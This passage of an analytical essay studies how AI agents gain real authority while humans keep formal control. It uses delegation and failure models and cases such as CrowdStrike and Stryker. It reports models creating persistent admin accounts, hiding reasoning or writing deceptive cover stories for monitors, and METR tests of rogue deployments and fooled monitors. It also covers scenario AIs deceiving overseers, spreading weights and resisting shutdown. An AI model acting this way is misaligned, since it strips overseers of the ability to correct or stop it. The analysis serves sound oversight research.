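People can keep every power to stop an agent and still lose control of what it does. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (actual control over the decision). For example, shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but top executives may dominate it. Those executives, in turn, often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose.

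In the model, a manager and a subordinate choose among projects that look alike until somebody investigates them. The manager learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate learns it with probability e. An informed manager picks the project she prefers. If only the subordinate is informed, she approves his proposal, because she might choose something worse by herself. If neither is informed, they do nothing. The subordinate therefore decides with probability

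(1 − E)e

Now let the subordinate be an AI agent that understands a network fault 90% of the time, so e = 0.9.

| Engineer informed (E) | Engineer decides | Agent in effect decides | No action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

The agent's share of decisions rises ninefold while the engineer's right to overrule it stays the same, so an audit of permissions would show no difference between the rows. Officials in *AI 2027* are near the bottom row by mid-2028. They still have to approve Agent-5's major decisions, but they almost always do.

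E is likely to fall as agents improve, even if nobody is careless. Let B be the profit from the manager's preferred project, and let α be the fraction of B that she can expect from the subordinate's preferred project. In the model, the gain from being informed is (1 − αe)B. Suppose α = 0.8. When e rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the gain falls from

(1 − 0.8 × 0.5)B = 0.60B

to

(1 − 0.8 × 0.9)B = 0.28B

Checking the agent's work is now worth less than half as much, so a sensible manager does less of it. Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgency also reduce checking. A manager with many subordinates can't study each one's work, and one with a short deadline investigates briefly or not at all. An engineer who supervises dozens of agents during an outage is both overloaded and short of time.

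Approving proposals blindly makes sense only if the subordinate's aims overlap enough with the manager's. The basic model assumes they do, so α is always positive. With a misaligned AI, α could be negative in the cases that matter most, and a manager who knew this would reject any proposal she couldn't check. A deceptive AI therefore benefits from making α look high, as Agent-5 does when it gives the committee false evidence of its loyalty.

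Part of the theory applies less well to software. In the model, the manager benefits from checking less, because a subordinate who expects her to overrule him puts less effort into finding good projects. An AI agent doesn't obviously need that encouragement. An operator could check it closely without reducing its effort, though this would still take engineers' time and slow repairs.

*Informal Authority in Organizations* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1999) argues that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority stays at the top of an organisation. A boss can delegate decisions only informally, through an understanding that both sides have reason to keep, and can take back the right to decide. A boss who does this to human staff may lose their trust. A company needn't worry about breaking a promise to its software, so it should find authority easier to take back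 from an AI agent than from an employee.

But this argument holds only if the boss can overturn the decision. With an AI agent, that depends on the company's technical controls working and on somebody knowing what to do instead. When E = 0.1, the company can still take the decision back, but somebody will know what to do instead only one time in ten.

### Doing the work without the agent

Engineers stay informed partly through practice, and they get less practice when automation works well. At TM Forum's Level 4, a new engineer might never learn to find a fault without help.

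Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found some evidence in medicine that skill can fade quickly. They studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. Before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without the AI. The study covered only a few months on each side of the change, and it was observational, so differences in patients or workload may explain some of the drop. Looking for growths is also a different skill from repairing networks.

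Manual fallback has worked in the electricity industry. In December 2015, hackers got into the control systems of three Ukrainian power distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations, switched the equipment by hand and restored power within hours, although the companies went without normal remote control for much longer. This worked because the equipment still had manual controls and the crews still knew how to use them.

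A company doesn't need to match the agent's performance to manage without it. Suppose a network has 600 faults a day and each engineer can handle 10. Before automation, the company employed 60 engineers for this work, and it now employs 12. If it withdraws the agent, those 12 can handle 120 faults a day, and the backlog grows by 480. That looks hopeless, but if only a fifth of the faults are serious,

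600 × 0.2 = 120

so the remaining engineers can just keep essential services running while customers wait for everything else. The company has no slack, however. If the engineers are out of practice and handle only 8 faults each, 24 serious faults go unrepaired every day.

Operators also have ways to keep withdrawal practical without preserving their old workforce. They can save earlier configurations and restore them automatically, or hire a rival supplier whose agent could take over without anyone returning to manual work, though switching helps less if both agents run on the same faulty model. Regulators can also require preparation. Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and other financial firms to have exit plans for technology suppliers that support critical functions. In the telecom roadmaps, it also helps that technicians still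 visit sites to replace broken hardware at Level 4.

These measures work best when operators rehearse them, and a long run without accidents can make rehearsal seem wasteful. Barrett and colleagues warn that organisations may mistake luck for proof that a safeguard was unnecessary. They also describe controllers who know they should shut an AI system down but won't, because revenue or services depend on it or because they have staked their reputations on the project.

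### Costly withdrawal and resisted withdrawal

An organisation that is unwilling to switch off a useful agent is in a different position from one whose agent is trying to avoid being switched off. Barrett and colleagues describe a similar distinction in the literature between passive loss of control, in which people stop overseeing AI in any meaningful way, and active loss of control, in which the AI undermines their control.

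Aghion and Tirole provide a way to think about the passive case. In what they call contingent delegation, a subordinate can act without approval, and the manager can reverse the action later at a cost. She does so only when the loss from leaving it alone is greater than that cost. Call the harm that withdrawal would prevent H and its cost C. If the attempt is certain to work, withdrawing an agent's authority is worthwhile when

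H > C

Resistance adds the probability p that the attempt works, and the condition becomes

pH > C

Suppose an agent will do $100 million of damage and shutting it down will cost $30 million. If the shutdown is certain to work, the company gains $70 million by going ahead. If it has only a 20% chance of working, it prevents an expected $20 million of damage, so the company is on average $10 million better off leaving the agent alone. Spare staff and tested backups can lower the cost of a shutdown, but they do little to raise its chance of working if the agent has copies or accounts that nobody knows about.

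An AI system that resists can affect every part of the calculation. It can make H look small by hiding evidence, or raise C by making itself hard to remove, as U3 does by infecting the machines its company needs. It can lower p by spreading to machines its owner doesn't control, as Agent-4 does when it sends out its weights. Barrett and colleagues raise the possibility that an AI system could also tamper with how it authenticates commands and treat its real controller as an impostor.

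An agent can also lower p without trying to resist anything. In July, OpenAI's models created administrator accounts that could have given them access after the company cancelled their original credentials, whatever the purpose of the accounts.

Dependence alone wouldn't give an operator's agent the high persistence score that AI systems get in the seizure scenarios, because its access would still end if the owner accepted the consequences of removing it. The scenarios require an AI system that keeps its access when its owner tries to remove it, or that deceives the owner into never trying. *AI 2027* relies on dependence more than the other scenarios do, but its Agent-5 also deceives its overseers.

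When withdrawing authority would be costly, an owner may put off a shutdown, as OpenEye probably would with U3, and the delay gives a hostile system more time to prepare to resist.

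## Can many separate grants add up to control across sectors?

Nearly every plan scores low on sector span because its agent works for one organisation, but each score covers only one grant. Suppose one company's agent tunes radio masts, another's restarts web servers and a third's schedules pumps at a waterworks. Each grant may be as narrow as its owner thinks. But if all three agents run on the same model, that model is working in three sectors, even though each agent's account is limited to one.

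Thousands of operators could make grants like these to agents running on a few models. In a correlated failure, the same fault appears at many operators at once. For example, a developer updates its model, the new version misreads a common type of alarm, and agents at 20 operators shut down healthy equipment on the same afternoon. In coordinated action, the agents shut down the equipment because they share a plan. Under unified control, a single administrator with power over all 20 operators' systems orders the shutdown. The operators might not be able to tell at the time which of these was happening.

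| | Correlated failure | Coordinated action | Unified control |
|---|---|---|---|
| What links the operators | A shared fault | A shared plan | A shared administrator |
| What happens when one operator recovers | Nothing changes elsewhere | The other agents may adapt | The administrator may take its systems back |
| Most direct remedy | Correct the fault | Cut the agents off from one another, or stop enough of them | Remove the administrator's access |

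Seizure scenarios usually end in unified or nearly unified control. A correlated failure could do as much damage as a seizure within hours, but it gives nobody new power. The agents in RAND's exercise are hard to classify as either, since they attack many sectors at once without communicating.

NGMN's supervisory agent had the combined authority of the agents it directed. For 20 operators, let Eᵢ be the effective authority of the agent at operator i. The union

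E₁ ∪ E₂ ∪ … ∪ E₂₀

might include power stations, banks and telephone exchanges, but nobody holds that authority unless something can direct all 20 agents.

### The odds of failing together

Reliability engineers have studied correlated failure since the 1970s because it can defeat backups. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, distinguish the root cause of such a failure from the coupling factor, the shared property that exposes several items to it. Their examples of coupling factors include the same software, the same procedures and the same maintenance staff. Operators whose agents run on one model share at least the same software.

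The most widely used method is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It divides each item's failures into those with their own cause and those with a shared cause, and β is the fraction with a shared cause.

Suppose each of 20 operators has a 1% chance that its agent will fail badly in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 20 fail is

0.01²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰

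which is negligible. If a tenth of the failures come from a shared cause, the chance is about

β × 0.01 = 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001

or one in a thousand. No operator could detect the difference by examining its own agent, which has a 1% chance of failing either way. The chance that at least one operator has a failure even drops slightly, from about 18% to 17%, because some of the failures now arrive together.

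The result depends on β, and engineers usually estimate it with checklists.

| β | Source of the value | Chance that all 20 fail in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Lowest value for control logic in IEC 61508, an international safety standard | 1 in 20,000 |
| 10% | Highest value for sensors and valves in the same standard | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30% | Worst possible score on a 1987 checklist | 1 in 333 |
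| 68% | Correlation between the errors of agents running on one language model | 1 in 147 |

The last row is a stand-in, because the checklists weren't designed for AI agents. It comes from *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), which measured how often agents running on the same model got the same forecasting questions wrong. The correlation was 0.68 on average over several families of models. When failures are rare, the correlation between two operators' failures in the beta-factor model is roughly β, so the two numbers are comparable in form. The same figure gives the number of independent forecasters that ten such agents are worth:

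10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4

But the 1 in 147 is only an illustration, because wrecking a network should be a rarer mistake than answering a hard question wrongly, and rare mistakes may be more or less alike than common ones.

Buying from different developers may not avoid the problem, because their models can make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Overlapping training data is one likely reason. The models are probably less alike than these figures suggest, because the error is the gap between a forecast and what happened, and all the models faced the same events. Two forecasters who knew nothing and always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that whether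 models are found to be too alike depends on what the researcher counts as independence and on which models and questions are tested.

Competition may not produce variety either. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off, because they all make the same mistakes. Operators that all choose the most reliable model could have the same problem.

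The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause disables every item, when it may disable only 3 operators out of 20. It doesn't cover cascades, in which one failure causes the next, as when a telephone outage stops a power company from reaching its repair crews. Stix and colleagues want anyone deploying AI in a high-stakes setting to look for cascades between AI systems and ordinary ones. The calculation also treats a one-minute outage the same as a one-month outage.

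The model's largest omission for takeover scenarios is intent, because it treats the shared cause as an accident with a stable rate. A hostile system could behave perfectly for years and then act at a time it chose, so a long record of independent, minor failures would be poor evidence about it.

### A bad update reaches 8.5 million machines

Some companies already have access to machines in many sectors, and a mistake by one of them can affect millions of machines. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' machines, and it regularly sends that software new rules for recognising attacks. On July 19, 2024, it sent a faulty set that crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the rules 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), but this did not restart the machines that had already crashed. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the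 CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices.

These were less than 1% of all Windows machines. They still ran enough critical services to ground flights, force broadcasters off air and cut customers off from healthcare and banking (Insurance Journal, 2024).

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new type of rule that had 21 fields, while the code on customers' machines supplied only 20 values. Earlier rules accepted anything in the 21st field, so the software never tried to read the missing value. One of the July rules required a value there, and the software read past the end of its list. Because it ran in the Windows kernel, the whole machine crashed. CrowdStrike had checked the rules with an automatic validator, but the validator was built on the false assumption that all 21 values would be present. CrowdStrike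 lists the success of several earlier releases among its reasons for trusting this one.

CrowdStrike stresses that the rules were configuration data, not program code. They were authorized to tell the security software what to look for, but in practice they could also stop the computer. Customers could hold back new versions of the security software itself but had much less control over the rules.

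CrowdStrike now releases rules in stages and lets customers choose when to accept them. If it had tried the July rules on 1% of the affected machines and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Staged release works well against accidents because a bug usually behaves the same way in the first group as in the last. It works less well against a hostile system, which could keep an update harmless until every group has it.

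### One account and 80,000 devices

A device-management account can provide similar reach within one company. On March 11, 2026, hackers attacked Stryker, an American medical equipment maker with more than 53,000 employees. Security Affairs' *Attack on Stryker's Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware*, citing an unnamed source, reports that they compromised an administrator's account and used it to create a new Global Administrator account. They then used the wipe command in Intune, Microsoft's tool for managing company devices, to erase nearly 80,000 devices in three hours. The identity agent in the invented example could have done the same.

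Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) describe disruption to orders, manufacturing and shipping. Some hospitals rescheduled operations that needed custom implants. Stryker first reported no malware, but later found that the intruders had used a malicious file to hide their activity. It removed the intruders and had restored its manufacturing, ordering and distribution systems about a month later, according to MedTech Dive.

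Stryker's products in Amazon's and Google's clouds kept running, including one that uses Microsoft's identity service for sign-in, and so did products built on Linux. Stryker also reported no sign that the intruders had reached its customers or suppliers. But a company filing that Boardroom Alpha reproduces describes disruption "including but not limited to the Microsoft environment".

On the five dimensions, the Stryker account scored high on reach and depth but low on sector span. CrowdStrike's update channel had high sector span, though nobody used it to take control. Someone with administrative power at the supplier of a management tool could in principle have reach, depth and sector span together, because the supplier's customers come from every sector. When CISA (2026) warned American organisations about attacks like the one on Stryker, WaterISAC's *CISA Urges Endpoint Management System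 Hardening Following Stryker Incident* passed the warning on to water utilities.

CISA's advice includes requiring a second administrator to approve any command to wipe devices. This would help much less if both administrators were agents running on the same model. If their judgments correlate as closely as the forecasts did, two approvals are worth about

2 ÷ (1 + 0.68) ≈ 1.2

independent ones.

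### Would a supplier put an agent in charge?

There is little public evidence that any supplier has given an AI agent this kind of power over its customers' machines. The roadmaps mostly concern agents that operators use on their own systems, and Microsoft bars accounts registered as agents from the Global Administrator role. CrowdStrike's security software includes AI that detects and responds to attacks on each machine, but this is a much narrower power than administering all of a customer's machines.

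But an agent might not need an administrator's role. If it wrote detection rules, and other software checked and released them without human review, it would have a path to every customer's machine. The supplier's access graph would look like the one with the maintenance scripts, with the path ending at other companies' machines.

AI developers are suppliers too. When a developer changes a model it hosts, it can change the behaviour of every agent that runs on that model, in every sector. Operators can reduce this dependence by staying on a fixed version or running a downloadable model on their own machines, though copies of a downloaded model would still share its faults. *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, warns that power may gather among model developers, chip suppliers and data centre owners. In one of its endings, a few firms, still controlled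 by people, have so much control over AI that even governments can't challenge them. A misaligned model that ran a developer's release process could gain much of the same reach, and this is the shortest route from many narrow grants to unified control.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose influence without an outage, a plot or a powerful administrator. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that institutions will have less reason to serve people as AI replaces human labour. For example, a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent citizens whose work it no longer needs. AI would also give the state more influence over culture, making it harder for those citizens to organise. Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would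 not be enough to prevent this, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan that would.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies such a loss of control as unintentional, with no single agent or defining event behind it. It could happen even if no grant scored high on any of the five dimensions, every credential expired on time, and every off switch worked.

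The sum of the grants could still be hard to withdraw. Suppose that agents at 20 companies together cause $1 billion of harm a year, which falls equally on all 20. A company that withdraws its agent loses $30 million and prevents $50 million of harm, but it receives only a twentieth of that benefit:

$50 million ÷ 20 = $2.5 million

So no company meets the earlier test for withdrawal, H > C, on its own, and each keeps its agent. The group does meet the test, because if all 20 withdrew, they would lose $600 million and avoid $1 billion of harm.

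A regulator could solve this by requiring all 20 to act, and critics think humanity would probably find such solutions. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the original paper, argues that people would still own capital after they stopped earning wages. If AI systems earned money, governments could tax it. Ownership might become very concentrated, but a few people would still hold power. They would be few enough to bargain with one another, and if their AI advisers were truthful, they would know what they were about to lose. The writer guesses that the chance of everyone losing power despite technical success at alignment is about a tenth of the chance of extreme concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment.

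The notes also argue that a slow process gives people time to understand it and respond. This is a good reason to expect some response, but nothing forces people to make a decision when the process has no defining event. The argument about capital also has a gap, because ownership and taxes depend on courts and tax offices. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether those institutions would keep working for people once AI did most of their work. Even if an AI system faithfully served a company or ministry, that would not make the company or ministry serve the public.

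Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that such scenarios leave out conflict. Their feedback loops only make matters worse, and the people in them slide towards catastrophe without organising any serious opposition. Historically, people have fought over new technologies and changed their course. Jedlička doesn't find this especially reassuring, because people also react to what they expect, much as a rumour of insolvency can cause a run on a sound bank. The expectation of very powerful AI could therefore cause an upheaval before the AI exists.

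Together, the objections make a smooth slide to total disempowerment look unlikely, at least if AI systems are truthful and do what their owners want. They are weaker arguments against an extreme concentration of power, which is a real risk according to the notes themselves.

### From a sum of grants to a takeover

Separate grants could add up to the kind of takeover in the seizure scenarios only if agents at different operators acted together. They would probably need to communicate, as the agents in OpenAI's July incident did through a shared package server. Agents at a bank and a waterworks rarely share a channel like that, although many can reach the public internet. Copies of one model might need very little communication, since they could reach the same plan by reasoning from the same news.

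The agents would also need a common aim, and running on the same model doesn't guarantee one. In the forecasting experiment, researchers told some agents to bet against the truth. Those agents' errors had a −0.33 correlation with those of honest agents on the same model, so different instructions were enough to make copies work against each other. An aim that training had instilled in every copy might survive such instructions. Agents at every operator would then share a goal before exchanging any messages.

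Varied equipment kept both historical cases from spreading further. CrowdStrike's faulty rules didn't affect Mac and Linux machines, and the attack on Stryker didn't affect its Linux products. Variety protects well against a single bug or command. But a capable agent could write separate commands for Windows and Linux, so variety would slow it down but might not stop it.

Local physical control is harder to bypass remotely. In 2024, Windows machines that stayed offline during the 78 minutes escaped the crash, and Microsoft published instructions for repairing the others by hand. Stryker's sales staff took orders manually where they could. An AI system with accounts at 20 operators would face the same obstacle at every site where someone could disconnect the equipment and run it without the network. TM Forum's Level 5 would weaken this protection if robots took over the technicians' site visits.

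## Where is AI already closest to the authority the scenarios assume?

The best-known takeover scenarios start inside the company that built the AI. The agents that AI developers run on their own machines are therefore a closer match than a telephone company's plan for its radio masts. Armed forces may also be a useful comparison, because AI ends up choosing targets in several scenarios.

U3 and Agent-4 start out writing their company's code and handling its security, while copies of themselves or weaker models monitor them. Real developers have already handed much of their coding and some of their monitoring to AI systems. There is much less evidence that any of them has put an AI system in charge of security.

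### Code and experiments

Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, while The Decoder puts the share above 90%. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's developers each produced eight times as much code as before coding agents arrived. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In its March survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was that one model, Mythos Preview, had quadrupled their output.

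For oversight, the raw volume matters more than the productivity. Suppose a developer used to write 500 lines a week and a colleague read all of them. At eight times the volume, a colleague with no extra time reads

500 ÷ 4,000 = 12.5%

Anthropic makes up some of the difference with automated review. The Next Web reports that the automated reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Claude's website before they reached users. Those bugs were presumably accidents, and catching sabotage by another copy of the same model is a different problem. Clymer's story assumes that the copies doing the checking would let such sabotage through.

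The agents also do research. Anthropic says they can run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. In April 2026, it published a demonstration of nine agents carrying out an AI safety project from start to finish. They proposed hypotheses, chose and ran their own experiments, and shared their findings on a common forum. After 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing, they had closed 97% of the performance gap they were working on, compared with 23% for two human researchers in a week. This was a single project with a measurable goal, which suits agents well.

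OpenAI has gone in the same direction, announcing in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, reports that OpenAI's research organisation now logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, whereas in June agents were doing less work than people. By mid-August, the median researcher who used coding agents used them for more than $600 worth of work a day at list prices, and researchers at the 90th percentile for more than $7,000.

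People at OpenAI still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. This is formal authority, and how much real authority comes with it depends on how closely they can follow the work. If an agent-workday means eight hours, each researcher's day comes with 3.1 × 8 = 24.8 hours of agent work. A researcher who spends two hours a day checking it has

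120 minutes ÷ 24.8 hours ≈ 5 minutes

for each hour of agent work. The heaviest users would have much less. OpenEye's fictional staff, who skim at most 1% of U3's experiments, are further along the same path.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside look at this work is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method. A METR team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff spent eleven weeks inside the company, until October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

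METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. The main evidence METR could publish is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4 times.

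METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Its guess, which it calls substantially uncertain, is that AI accounts for about 80% of it. On a simple reading, a doubling adds 1.0 to the old pace, and AI supplies 0.8 of that:

2.0 − 0.8 × 1.0 = 1.2

Anthropic would still be moving 1.2 times as fast as before without the AI's contribution.

None of these numbers measures authority. A company whose agents ask permission for every job could speed up as much as one whose agents never ask, if it approves requests quickly. But the acceleration gives Anthropic a strong reason to grant its agents more authority, since each wait for approval now holds up more progress.

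A less prominent finding better shows how close Anthropic is to the scenarios. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life". Agent-4 designs its own successor, whereas people design Anthropic's next models with help from agents. In Fortune (2026), OpenAI similarly admits that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to AI that fully improves itself.

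### What the public can't check

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow the research down. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also had limited access to internal systems and unreleased models.

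*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, which also differ. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. The difference between the versions is small, but it concerns whether the speedup has reached two, a number that matters for Anthropic's safety policy.

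In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further, judging from the assessment that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models.

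Anthropic has begun to publish more, including *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of its research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to bring in outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would especially need to check the computing figures, because partway through METR's assessment Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it splits compute between capabilities and safety.

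To judge an agent's effective authority, an outsider would need to know what its account can change, whether it can grant rights, which other agents follow its instructions, and which programs run the code it writes. Research speed and computing budgets wouldn't reveal these details. Companies have security reasons not to publish them, so any score for their internal agents is based on a few general statements.

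### Permissions, monitors and removal

In early 2026, METR found that agents inside AI companies often have permissions comparable to those of human employees, according to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a campaign article. METR knew of no company with strict requirements for human oversight of what the agents do. Employees' permissions vary widely, however. A junior researcher may be able to start experiments on a cluster, while a systems administrator can decide who else may use it.

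There is little public evidence on how much authority AI has in security work, and what exists is old. According to Anthropic's staff survey of August 2025, its security team used Claude to analyse unfamiliar code, with people remaining responsible for the result. Agent-4 has far more authority in AI 2027, where it runs its company's cybersecurity. A developer could have moved much closer to that since 2025 without announcing it, especially as its models have become so good at finding flaws in software.

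METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) tested whether internal agents could start a *rogue deployment*, in which a group of agents keeps working without the company's knowledge or approval. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the agents could not have hidden a sizeable deployment from an active investigation or kept it going through a high-priority effort to shut it down.

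Part of the reason was that the agents could finish some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but were much weaker at stealth, strategy and anticipating an opponent. METR also knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. When agents misbehaved, they were usually trying to finish a hard task or appear to have finished it.

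Stopping U3, by contrast, would take nearly six months of human labour. But METR's finding describes models from February and March 2026, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. OpenAI removed the administrator accounts that its models created in July, which fits METR's judgment that a determined company could still defeat a rogue deployment. Companies could also have silently withdrawn from METR's exercise at any point to avoid reporting an embarrassing result.

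METR found that real monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. A METR researcher who spent several weeks inside Anthropic, acting in place of an AI model, could disable or fool its monitors with modest effort. METR thought that models of the time would find this very hard, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reported gaps in the monitoring of internal agents in July, and OpenAI has since widened its coverage.

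METR's confidence in spring depended on the best models having to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, which let monitors read it. Models may now have less need to write it out.

### Models that stay inside the company

In November, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI described a widening gap between the capabilities of the companies' strongest models and the companies' ability to control them. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. The sources said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that some of the most advanced hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a deceptive "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

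Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. One option under discussion is to keep future frontier models for internal use. OpenAI told Axios that it has adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it may slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. It also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

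The five dimensions support Anthropic on this point. Withholding a model from outside customers limits its sector span and keeps criminals from using it. But it doesn't reduce what the model can reach inside the company, what it can change there, how hard it is to remove, or what it can do to the monitors. U3 and Agent-4 build their early power on those four dimensions, before the public has access to either.

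Anthropic already uses one unreleased model for its own work. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes the model, which Anthropic's August risk report calls Model 2. The company said it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, but it used Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. Mythos 5 also took most of the unsanctioned online actions in AISI's tests. It may not behave the same way at Anthropic, but the results make the permissions it has there more important.

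Axios's sources are anonymous, and it refers to "many employees" without giving a number. People worried enough to speak to a reporter may also be more pessimistic than their colleagues. In their replies, both companies accept that safety could delay their models, which is some reason to take the account seriously.

### Recommending targets and striking them

AI can greatly affect a war without the authority to fire weapons. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Maven, a military system built by the software company Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war on Iran that began on February 28. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision.

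If that is right, Claude scored low on depth, however many targets it helped to find, because a person had to agree before anything happened. Its real authority could still have been large. A thousand targets in a day is one every

86,400 seconds ÷ 1,000 ≈ 86 seconds

Each strike may have had more than 86 seconds of review, since many officers can work in parallel and planners may have checked some targets before the war. If 40 officers each spent 12 hours reviewing targets, each target would get about 29 minutes. With five officers, it would get less than four. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the smaller team would less often be informed, so the software would more often effectively decide.

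One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and Amodei said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. If over-reliance on AI did contribute, human approval was in place and failed to prevent the strike. But people have also bombed the wrong buildings because of outdated intelligence when no AI was involved.

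### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that the Pentagon then cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that within hours OpenAI announced it would supply models for classified networks. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's safety concerns, though critics argue that its agreement leaves broad room for military use.

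The refusal removed one possible limit on an AI system's authority over weapons, a supplier's contract, and left the government to decide whether to grant that authority. OpenAI stepped in quickly, which suggests that such contracts are a weak limit unless every capable supplier insists on the same terms.

Anthropic's court fight has also depended on who can change or withhold a model. In September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the supply-chain label. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A California court had earlier found that a parallel label, issued under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation. A military sees a supplier that can alter a model during a war as a danger,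 but the same ability might be one of the quickest ways to stop the model if it misbehaved.

### Rules on weapons and nuclear command

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve every shot, so a commander could exercise judgment by choosing the area, time and type of target, then letting the weapon select and attack individual targets. Senior officials must review many such weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

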